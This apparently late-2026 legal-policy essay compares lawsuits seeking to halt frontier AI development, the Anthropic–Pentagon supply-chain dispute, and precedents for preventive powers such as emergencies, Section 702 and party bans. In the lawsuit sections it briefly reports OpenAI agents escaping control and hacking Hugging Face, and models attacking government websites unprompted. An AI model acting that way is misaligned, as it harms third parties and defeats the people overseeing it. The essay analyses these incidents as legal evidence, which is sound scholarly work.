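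The broadest suit was filed in San Francisco on November 12. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, and they want a judge to stop all five from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort.

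| | Florida | Eight states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division |
| Main legal claims | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | Violations of consumer-protection laws | Unfair business practices, public nuisance |
| Limit on development | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | In some of the demands, no self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values | No further development of the most advanced models |
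| Position in mid-November 2026 | Motion undecided | Pending | Just filed |

The status of Florida's motion comes from Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). When that article was published, the motion had been before the judge for more than six weeks.

### Proof from the companies' own leaders

The plaintiffs here can quote the defendants, whereas plaintiffs who warn of a future disaster usually have to rely on their own experts. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* lists some of the statements in Uthmeier's motion. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep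 them under control. The nonprofits similarly quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

Both suits also cite real incidents, including the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The nonprofits add that models have attacked government websites on their own.

The statements make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction. They are less useful as proof that disaster is likely, because "a meaningful risk" might mean 2 percent or 30. Uthmeier also overstates what the executives agreed to. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes his claim that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" an injunction and "asked the government to tie them to the mast," as Ulysses had his sailors do to keep him from the Sirens. Altman had called for the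 industry to slow down, and OpenAI says it wants rules for every developer, but it never asked a Florida judge to approve its models.

Florida argues that under the state's trade-practices law, the attorney general needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an injunction, which he can do by showing that he will probably win the case. If the judge agrees, Florida won't have to prove separately that irreparable harm is likely.

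Florida's main claims would then fit poorly with the order it wants. If Uthmeier proves that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise, a judge could easily order the company to stop saying so. It is much harder to see why the judge should also stop OpenAI from training its next model, since a company can train a model without deceiving anyone. The eight states, which rely on consumer protection, have the same difficulty.

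The nonprofits' claims are better suited to early action because the nonprofits allege that developing such models is itself unlawful. California's unfair-competition law allows an injunction against someone who "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so it can apply before the harm occurs. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted the staff time a doctors' association had spent countering an insurer's policy as such a loss, and the nonprofits may try a similar argument. To sue over a public nuisance, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury different from the public's, and an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would injure the nonprofits in much the same way as everyone else.

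Judges have occasionally ordered a company to reduce a risk that might never cause harm. In the 1970s Reserve Mining was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth, Minnesota. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos. A federal trial judge shut down the plant in April 1974, but an appeals court let it reopen within two days. The full appeals court found in 1975 that nobody could say the fibers would probably make people ill. It still ordered the company to stop the dumping within a reasonable time, because federal water law covered pollution "endangering" health. The dumping ended in 1980.

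This is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to halt AI development, but it depended on a statute that named the danger. None of the 2026 suits can rely on a comparable law on frontier AI. The judges also had fiber samples to study, whereas an AI model that hasn't been trained yet can't be tested.

A 2010 case points the other way. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused an oil spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension, partly because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. Meta or Google could make the same objection to a suit that relies on OpenAI's accidents.

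### Whether stopping one company would help

OpenAI's responsibility for the Hugging Face attack is clear, since the company itself traced the intrusion to its agents. Linking its next training run to a catastrophe would take a longer chain of events. The run would have to produce a much more capable model, the model would have to get past the company's controls, and people would have to be unable to stop it afterwards. In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court held that a similar chain of possibilities was too speculative to give the plaintiffs standing.

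Even a judge who accepted all that might doubt that stopping OpenAI would make anyone safer while its rivals carried on. Plaintiffs have a partial answer in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about greenhouse gases from cars, in which the Supreme Court held that a state could sue even though limiting American emissions would slow climate change only slightly. The answer is partial because any cut in carbon dioxide reduces warming a little, whereas halting one AI company might send its customers and researchers to a more careless competitor. The nonprofits avoid much of this problem by suing five companies together, though no California judge can stop a developer in China.

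Three days before Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models and would resume only with better safeguards. A defendant in a US court usually can't end a lawsuit by suspending the conduct at issue, because it could resume it once the case was over. But the pause makes an emergency order seem less urgent. Florida's best reply is that only a court order would let someone outside OpenAI decide when the pause ends.

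### What an order to stop can achieve

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) studied about 1,400 incidents in a public database of harms involving AI and kept the 1,213 in which AI was not incidental. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80 percent. In the other 241, the company or another private institution withdrew the system 76 times, an agency or executive ordered a halt 58 times, and a court did so 41 times. Cloud or platform providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic controls stopped 32.

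Courts issued 41 orders that stopped the system, in about 3 percent of the incidents. One canceled Deanna Amato's Robodebt debt after the Australian government had stopped using income averaging. Another halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

These shares are rough. Two language models from rival companies classified the incidents, and in about 80 percent of them their labels for what had stopped the system matched. Perez settled the rest using rules he had set in advance. He also checked 24 cases in which the labels matched, and changed the label in 5. The database misses many dangers that someone averted quietly, so it probably understates how often systems stop in time.

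His finding about missing powers is more useful here. In 632 incidents, nobody could stop the system because something they needed to do so didn't exist. Usually this was legal authority, which a court or legislature could supply. But in 30 of the 35 such incidents that involved AI acting with little supervision, the technology to stop it didn't exist. A judge's order wouldn't help in those cases because nobody could carry it out.

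Even when a company can obey an order, it is difficult to check that it has. The Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum, a photo app, had used customers' pictures for facial recognition without proper consent. In 2021 it ordered the company to delete the pictures' face data and every model built with it. A 2024 order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid had similar terms. In both cases the evidence of deletion was a sworn statement from the company. Anyone can copy a model quickly, and an outsider may not recognize a copy that has been trained further. The threat of a perjury charge is a reasonable safeguard against a photo app, but it would be a weak one against a company that expected its next model to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or against an executive who had hidden a copy in order to seize power.

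A defendant can also obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. A federal judge ordered Apple to let app developers link to payment pages outside its App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, restricted where they could appear, and showed users a warning screen designed to discourage them from using the links. The judge held the company in contempt in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed her remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can punish a company for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction's text doesn't mention the conduct.

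That ruling will matter to anyone drafting an order about AI training. An order barring OpenAI from developing a "new" model would leave unclear whether it could keep improving the old one. The demand that self-improving models be aligned with human values is even vaguer, since researchers don't agree on how to test for that. US courts generally require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant may not do, and neither phrase is nearly specific enough.

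Florida's request also has a geographical limit. Tom's Hardware notes that the state law behind it provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state." If the judge reads those words literally, OpenAI could keep training in any data center outside Florida.

The nonprofits might not be able to afford a preliminary injunction. California judges who grant one must normally require the plaintiff to guarantee the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Public agencies are exempt, but most private groups aren't. A few months' delay could cost five of the world's largest AI developers many billions of dollars, far more than the nonprofits could guarantee. They would have to persuade the judge to accept a token sum or wait for a full trial.

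A judge can supervise a company that uses machine learning without understanding the technology, because courts can appoint experts and monitors. In 2006, a federal court put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons. That arrangement lasted for many years because the prisons changed slowly and the court had time. AI developers may change their training methods several times before lawyers finish arguing about a monitor's first report. Under Florida's proposal, the independent third party would make the real decisions. It would in effect run a licensing system, but no legislature would have chosen the people in charge or told them what standard to apply.

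Aviation regulators do this better. The US authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash. They let it fly again 20 months later, after specifying the software changes each aircraft needed. Perez emphasizes that a good stop order covers the whole sequence, including who investigates, who checks the repair, and when the system may restart. Courts could write such conditions, but they would have to get the technical knowledge from someone else.

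The executive branch can also stop an AI system far more quickly than a court can. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government told the company to bar all foreigners from that model and from Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after it had trained a filter to block a known way around its safeguards. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, and no judge examined the evidence before the order took effect.

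### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuits show how courts handle a government that claims to be preventing harm. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025, and Anthropic became the first frontier developer to run models on the military's classified networks. That September, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic eventually gave up every restriction except its bans on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that kill without human control.

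Forethought had hoped that a government would find it hard to change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic change its terms. On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would cut Anthropic off. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label no US company had publicly received before under the laws he used. The Pentagon ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

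Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 covers contracts for military information systems and defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary." The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, and an order under it can extend to civilian agencies after a review. Challenges to FASCSA orders go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

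In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the orders on March 26, less than a month after the announcement. She found that the Pentagon had apparently retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, which was made under a different law, so Anthropic remained blacklisted while the court considered the case (Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic*, 2026).

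Lin made her ruling final on August 27. She held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms is not an adversary committing sabotage, so the designation under Section 3252 was unlawful. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors not do any business with it.

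The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which counts as manipulating it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think the law required a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" and said they had "no quarrel" with the result in California, where the statute was different.

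They did disagree with Lin on free speech. They thought the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions about AI. They also found that the department had notified the company promptly and given it a chance to respond.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading a contractor must either accept the secretary's demands or risk legally becoming a national security threat. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, her opinion said that Congress had been worried about things like sabotage by foreign enemies, not about an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

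Henderson has the better reading. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously," which suggest hidden interference, and almost every software company decides what its product will refuse to do. The majority's practical concern is still serious, since no army wants a defense system that might stop working during an attack because its supplier disapproves. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by declining to renew the contract and buying from someone else, without labeling Anthropic a security risk.

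The two courts reached different results partly because the statutes differ and partly because the courts treated the government's fears differently. The D.C. Circuit found it enough that the department "reasonably feared" what Anthropic might do. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* also had reasonable fears, but the Supreme Court required their injury to be certainly impending. A government trying to prevent a future harm therefore gets much more benefit of the doubt than a citizen trying to do the same, especially when it cites national security. Judges have sound reasons to hesitate before overruling officers on military matters, as they did in *Winter*. As a result, courts are weakest against a president who presents a step toward entrenchment as a defense measure.

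The timing also favored the government. If the 180 days began in early March, the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars. The company knew what the government had done and could afford excellent lawyers, but it still got protection under only one of the two laws. If the military had used an unrestricted Claude to watch someone, that person would probably never have learned enough to sue.

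Anthropic petitioned on October 13 for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreigners to presumptively cover every government contractor. Anthropic also objects that the majority excused gaps in the procedure because a fuller hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If that account is accurate, the reasoning is troubling, because it would make a hearing less necessary when officials are unwilling to listen.

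The government opposed the petition on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. That prediction now seems less likely to hold. Lotshaw (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* that in early December the same court declined to revisit a ruling that had let the administration expand fast-track deportations.

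### Rulings that would settle the question

A single trial judge will probably decide Florida's motion, so the decision won't settle much until an appeals court reviews it. If that court upheld a halt to training, consumer-protection law would prove a far stronger preventive tool than most lawyers assumed. If it upheld only the limits on advertising, states would know they need a statute aimed at the danger itself, like the water law in the Reserve Mining case.

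In California, an early ruling on whether the nonprofits may sue would be nearly as informative as a verdict. A judge who let the nuisance claim go to trial would have accepted that the risk of a catastrophe can count as a present injury to the public. The companies would then probably have to hand over their internal estimates of that risk, which could help legislators even if the plaintiffs lost.

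A rehearing in Anthropic's case could decide whether a supplier can refuse to build tools for mass surveillance without the government treating it as a threat. The most useful ruling would specify how much evidence officials need before judges accept a national security claim. If the full court lets the September decision stand, other suppliers will have good reason to drop such limits before anyone asks them to.

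No one in these cases asks a judge to stop a government from using AI to entrench itself. Anthropic's case comes closest, but it concerns the right to refuse a customer, and the Pentagon can still buy AI without Anthropic's limits elsewhere. A case against entrenchment would probably start with a dismissed inspector or a soldier who refused to hand over control of a weapons system. A judge would have to order the system's removal on incomplete evidence while officials insisted that national security required keeping it. Even then, the ruling would achieve little until someone independent had confirmed that the system was off.

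## Whether preventive powers stay within their limits

If courts can rarely act in time, officials must do much of the prevention, and they may keep a power after the danger has passed or use it for something else. Governments have long held preventive powers, and their record is mixed. US presidents seldom let a state of emergency end, and the FBI misused a surveillance law on a very large scale. German judges have rarely banned anti-democratic parties, while Cambodia's highest court dissolved the government's only serious rival. Aviation regulators have mostly used their powers only for aviation.

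### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

In 1973 the US Senate set up a committee to look for emergency powers that were still in force after their emergencies had ended. It found 470 that Congress had granted over the previous half century and never taken back, according to The Conference Board's *National Emergencies*. Congress tried to fix this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president must now announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

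Presidents usually renew national emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. In 47 cases a president had declared or renewed the emergency within the previous year, and 24 of those emergencies were more than ten years old. Other counts differ slightly, partly because presidents sometimes neither renew nor end an emergency, as seems to have happened with the one declared for swine flu in 2009.

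The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025).

A long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Nearly all long-running US emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents mostly use for sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report that such emergencies often last nearly a decade, and that Congress has repeatedly told presidents to use the law. Sanctions such as freezing a Belarusian official's bank account don't help an American president stay in office. The worry is that presidents who routinely declare emergencies will start declaring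 them to avoid asking Congress for a new law.

Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that this has already happened. On his first day back in office, President Trump declared an emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Meanwhile, the administration was trying to block new wind farms, which makes the stated reason hard to believe. By Diamond's count, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in one year as any of his recent predecessors did in four or eight. The count is rough because it includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency."

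Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held such votes unconstitutional, so Congress now needs either the president's consent or a two-thirds majority in each house. It has ended only one emergency, for COVID-19, in April 2023, with President Biden's signature. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution.

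Judges often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists, because they consider that a political question, but they are more willing to decide what an emergency allows. The February 2026 tariff ruling was about what IEEPA allows. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports Chief Justice John Roberts's view that courts should be skeptical when a president uses a claimed emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress. The ruling affected more than $130 billion that the government had already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It did not overturn the emergency declaration, and the Brennan Center's list shows that Trump renewed the trade emergency on March 24, about a month after the ruling.

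### Pandemic powers in Michigan and Pennsylvania

In 2020, governors used emergency powers to close businesses and limit gatherings. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, relied partly on a 1945 law that let a governor extend an emergency indefinitely. That October, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down the law, four to three, ruling that the legislature had handed over too much of its authority. Within days, the state health department imposed many of the same restrictions under a public health law.

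Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's COVID emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled, much as in *Chadha*, that the vote had no effect without the governor's signature. In May 2021, voters amended the constitution so that an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and legislators can end one sooner without the governor's approval. They ended Wolf's the following month. The new limit may also have done some harm, since an emergency over opioid overdoses lapsed that August when legislators chose not to extend it.

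Frazier, in his Cato Institute piece, complains that reforms like these came only after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms needlessly partisan. He wants AI emergency declarations to expire after something like 14 days unless the legislature approves them, and he would rule out the most sweeping tools in advance.

People still disagree about whether the pandemic restrictions were excessive. The restrictions did not help governors entrench themselves, since the November 2020 elections took place on schedule and legislators, judges and voters cut back the governors' emergency powers.

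Legislative approval is a much weaker check when the ruling party dominates the legislature. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared a "state of danger" over the war in Ukraine in May 2022. It could then override ordinary laws by decree, and the majority held by Orbán's party, Fidesz, extended this power for years.

### Section 702

Section 702, which *Clapper* left in place, dates from 2008. US intelligence agencies use it to target foreigners abroad, but they also collect the messages Americans exchange with those foreigners. The FBI can search these messages without a warrant. A special court that meets in secret reviews the program's rules about once a year.

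Critics often cite 278,000 FBI searches. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, gives this as the number run in a single year, but the figure comes from a court opinion released in May 2023, and press reports at the time described it as a count of improper searches. Agents had looked up people arrested at racial-justice protests and people suspected of taking part in the January 6 riot. An analyst who suspected foreign influence ran a search covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient connection to foreign influence.

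The FBI then changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress extended the law for two years and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

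According to government figures, FBI searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later, and to 5,518 in 2024. More than half of the first total came from one investigation of a foreign cyberattack, so that year was unusual. Even so, the fall is good evidence that officials can limit a preventive power without abolishing it.

The evidence for perfect compliance is weaker. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches now follow the rules, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. But in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals or records the law requires. A percentage based on recorded searches would leave out any unrecorded ones.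 The court still approved another year of surveillance, and the government missed its September deadline for releasing the ruling, according to a WIRED report reposted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.

Ordinary courts have given victims little help. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for a defendant's messages without a warrant. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the rules in good faith.

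Section 702 also has an expiry date. The House voted 235 to 191 in April 2026 to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Section 702 lapsed at midnight on June 12. Collection continued because the law allows it until the court's latest yearly approval ends in March 2027 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected.

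So far the expiry date has stopped very little, but it has given reformers leverage because the law's supporters need votes to renew it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the law before his own party took control of Congress in January. Senior officials made the same request because they thought the new Congress would probably demand stronger warrant requirements (Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026). More than two dozen groups, including the ACLU and EFF, asked Congress to keep the renewal out of any bill it must pass before the end of the year (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*).

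### Bans on anti-democratic parties

Banning a party because it would abolish democracy is the closest precedent for preventing lock-in by law. The idea owes much to Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who fled to the United States after Hitler took power. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937), he argued that fascism was less a set of beliefs than a technique for winning power. Fascists used the free speech, elections and parliamentary seats that democracy gave them to destroy it. Loewenstein thought democracies should ban private militias, political uniforms and subversive parties, and he accepted that they might have to suspend some basic rights for a while.

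His argument has the same structure as the modern case for safeguards against entrenchment, and the same weakness, because a government can call its opponents fascists to justify banning them. How well a ban works therefore depends on who decides to impose it and how near the danger must be before they can.

West Germany's 1949 constitution allowed bans on parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one, and two-thirds of the judges hearing the case must agree. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The Communists had won 2.2 percent of the vote in 1953, but the court held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of success. Prosecutors investigated many thousands of suspected communists in those years. A new communist party operated legally from 1968.

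The court changed its test in 2017, when it ruled on a request from Germany's upper house to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), which wanted an ethnically defined state. The judges found that the party's aims violated human dignity and resembled those of the Nazis, but they refused the ban because there was no specific and weighty evidence that the NPD might succeed. It had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the previous federal election and held no seats in any state parliament. The new test requires only that success be possible, even if it is neither near nor probable. This is far less than the "likely" harm that a US court requires before it grants a preliminary injunction.

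The judges pointed out that legislators could choose a milder measure. Parliament then amended the constitution to let the court cut off an anti-democratic party's public funding, and in January 2024 the court barred the NPD's successor from such funding for six years.

**Turkey.** The Welfare Party, or Refah, was much stronger. It won about 22 percent of the vote in the 1995 election and led a coalition government from June 1996. The army forced it out of office, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998. Refah complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which unanimously upheld the dissolution in 2003.

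The European judges asked whether there was plausible evidence that the danger to democracy was sufficiently imminent. They also asked whether the party was responsible for what its leaders had said and done, and whether those words and actions gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy. Refah's leaders had called for Islamic law and for separate legal systems for different religious groups, and had not ruled out force. The court cited a January 1997 poll that put Refah at 38 percent and a forecast that it could reach 67 percent about four years later. It held that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and started to carry out its program.

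The judges may have been right about the danger, but the ban achieved little. Former Refah politicians, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a more moderate party in 2001 and won the 2002 election, so they were already in office when the European court ruled. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court came within one vote of banning that party too. Erdoğan later brought much of the judiciary under his control, and we can't know whether a ban in 2008 would have prevented this. An advocate of militant democracy could say that the judges should have acted again. A critic could reply that repeated bans led his supporters to see the courts as a political enemy and made the courts easier for him to capture.

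Turkey also banned parties that posed no such threat. Its Constitutional Court dissolved the United Communist Party in 1991, partly because of the word "communist" in its name, before the party had really begun its work. The European court found a violation in that case and in most of the other Turkish bans it examined.

Banning a political party can cause the entrenchment it is supposed to prevent. In November 2017, Cambodia's Supreme Court, whose president held a senior position in the ruling party, dissolved the main opposition party over an alleged plot to overthrow the government. The opposition party held 55 of the 123 seats in parliament. In the election eight months later, the ruling party won all 125 seats in the enlarged parliament.

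### The dispute over the AfD

Germany may soon have to apply its 2017 test to a party that could win. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) took almost 21 percent of the vote in the 2025 federal election. It won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on September 6, 2026, after which several state premiers and federal ministers called for an examination or an immediate application for a ban, according to Nichau (2026) in *unerwartet*.

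Not all civil-liberties lawyers distrust prevention. In June the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which usually sues the state to protect people's freedoms, published a legal opinion that found the AfD unconstitutional. In August at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter asking politicians to start proceedings to ban the party "before it is too late" (n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). By early November more than a million people had signed petitions for an examination of a ban (Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot*, 2026).

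In a May poll reported in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* (2026), 47 percent opposed a ban on the AfD and 38 percent supported one. Some politicians, including Defense Minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, want something narrower. They favor a legal examination but don't expect a ban on the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). German law lets the court ban an independent section of a party without banning the rest.

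Henzler and Steinke report in *Kommt Bewegung in die Debatte um ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren?* that the court can open a case only if the government or one of the two houses of parliament applies, and that all three were still hesitating in October. This rule protects the AfD from an overeager judge, but it also makes a ban depend on who holds office. If the AfD ever led the federal government, that government would probably not ask the court to ban the party.

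Under the 2017 test, the NPD was too weak to ban, but a party strong enough to ban has millions of voters who would lose their chosen representatives. A rule that let officials act against an AI developer only once it could threaten the state would create the same timing problem. By then, many customers, and perhaps a government, might depend on the developer.

### Licensing aircraft and inspecting uranium

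Technical licensing has a better record. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets published standards, for example that the aircraft can keep climbing after an engine fails during takeoff. The FAA has had this power since 1958, and there is no well-known case in which it refused to certify an aircraft in order to punish a president's opponents.

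Preventive powers have sometimes harmed individuals. In 1993 the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a famous air-show pilot in his seventies, after two inspectors doubted his mental fitness. He got his US medical certificate back in 1995. In 2000 Congress gave pilots a fast way to appeal emergency orders to a board outside the FAA. In this case, one person's remedy led to a better preventive system for everyone it covered.

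The FAA's worst recent failure was exercising too little control. It let Boeing's own employees approve much of the work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before the plane was grounded. A licensing body can stay within its powers and still fail to prevent the harm it was set up to prevent, and if that harm were lock-in, it could not be undone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Its inspectors count and measure uranium and plutonium under agreements each country has accepted. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had hidden a weapons program from them. The agency wanted wider access but could not expand its own powers, so it obtained that access through an additional agreement in 1997, and only in countries that chose to sign. It also can't force a country to cooperate, and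 North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002.

Even this system has drawn serious complaints. In the 1990s the United States used a separate United Nations inspection body in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's government, as the press revealed in 1999. The nuclear treaty behind this system also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding everyone else to acquire them. It has probably made nuclear war less likely, but it has also preserved those five countries' advantage. An international agreement to limit advanced AI could likewise preserve the advantage of whichever countries led when they signed it.

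### What went with restraint

| | US emergency and pandemic powers | Section 702 | Party bans | Aircraft and nuclear controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced restrictions | Mostly foreign targets of sanctions; residents and businesses in the pandemic | Foreigners abroad and Americans who wrote to them | Parties, their leaders and voters | Manufacturers and pilots; states without nuclear weapons |
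| Who reviewed the power | Legislatures; courts, mainly on what the law allowed | A secret court, Justice Department auditors, Congress | National courts; in Europe, also the human rights court | An outside board and courts for aviation; a board of 35 countries for nuclear inspections |
| Whether it expired | Yearly, but presidents renew it; after 21 days in Pennsylvania without legislative approval | In June 2026, but collection can run to March 2027 | No | No |
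| Abuse found | Doubtful emergencies used to avoid Congress | More than 278,000 improper searches; later, unrecorded ones | Bans on harmless parties in Turkey and on the main opposition in Cambodia | A pilot grounded on thin evidence; spying through a related body in Iraq |
| Whether anyone reversed it | Courts struck down the tariffs and Michigan's law; most emergencies continue | Partly: recorded searches fell sharply | Rarely in time to help the party | The pilot flew again; a new body replaced the one in Iraq |

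Preventive powers stayed closer to their purpose when their holders could not extend them alone. Pennsylvania's governor needs the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 21 days, and a German government that wants to ban a rival party needs the agreement of two-thirds of the judges hearing the case. A US president, however, can renew a national emergency each year without anyone's approval. An expiry date by itself made less difference. Aircraft certification stayed close to its purpose without one, while presidents routinely renew emergencies that would otherwise expire under the National Emergencies Act.

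It also helped that the people affected could see these powers being used. A party knows when a court is trying to ban it, and a pilot knows when he has lost his certificate, so each can object. The 19,000 donors did not know that the FBI had looked them up. It is also easier to see when someone exceeds a narrow power. If an aviation inspector asks an airline about its political donations, everyone involved can tell that something is wrong, but almost anything can be called a threat to national security.

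These safeguards work only if the reviewers are independent. Cambodia's highest court decided the opposition's case, but the court was not independent. The safeguards therefore offer the least protection in countries without independent courts, where they are needed most.

The comparison with aircraft regulation may be too favorable to a future AI licensing agency. Officials gain very little by abusing their power over wing design, but they could gain a great deal from deciding which AI systems people may use and what those systems may output. The agency would probably keep many of its test results secret, as the intelligence agencies do, and it would have no agreed test for dangerous AI as concrete as the one for engine failure. It could copy some of the better features of aviation regulation, such as published standards and appeals to an outside body, but its incentives would be closer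 to those of a surveillance agency.

### Why these cases give no rate

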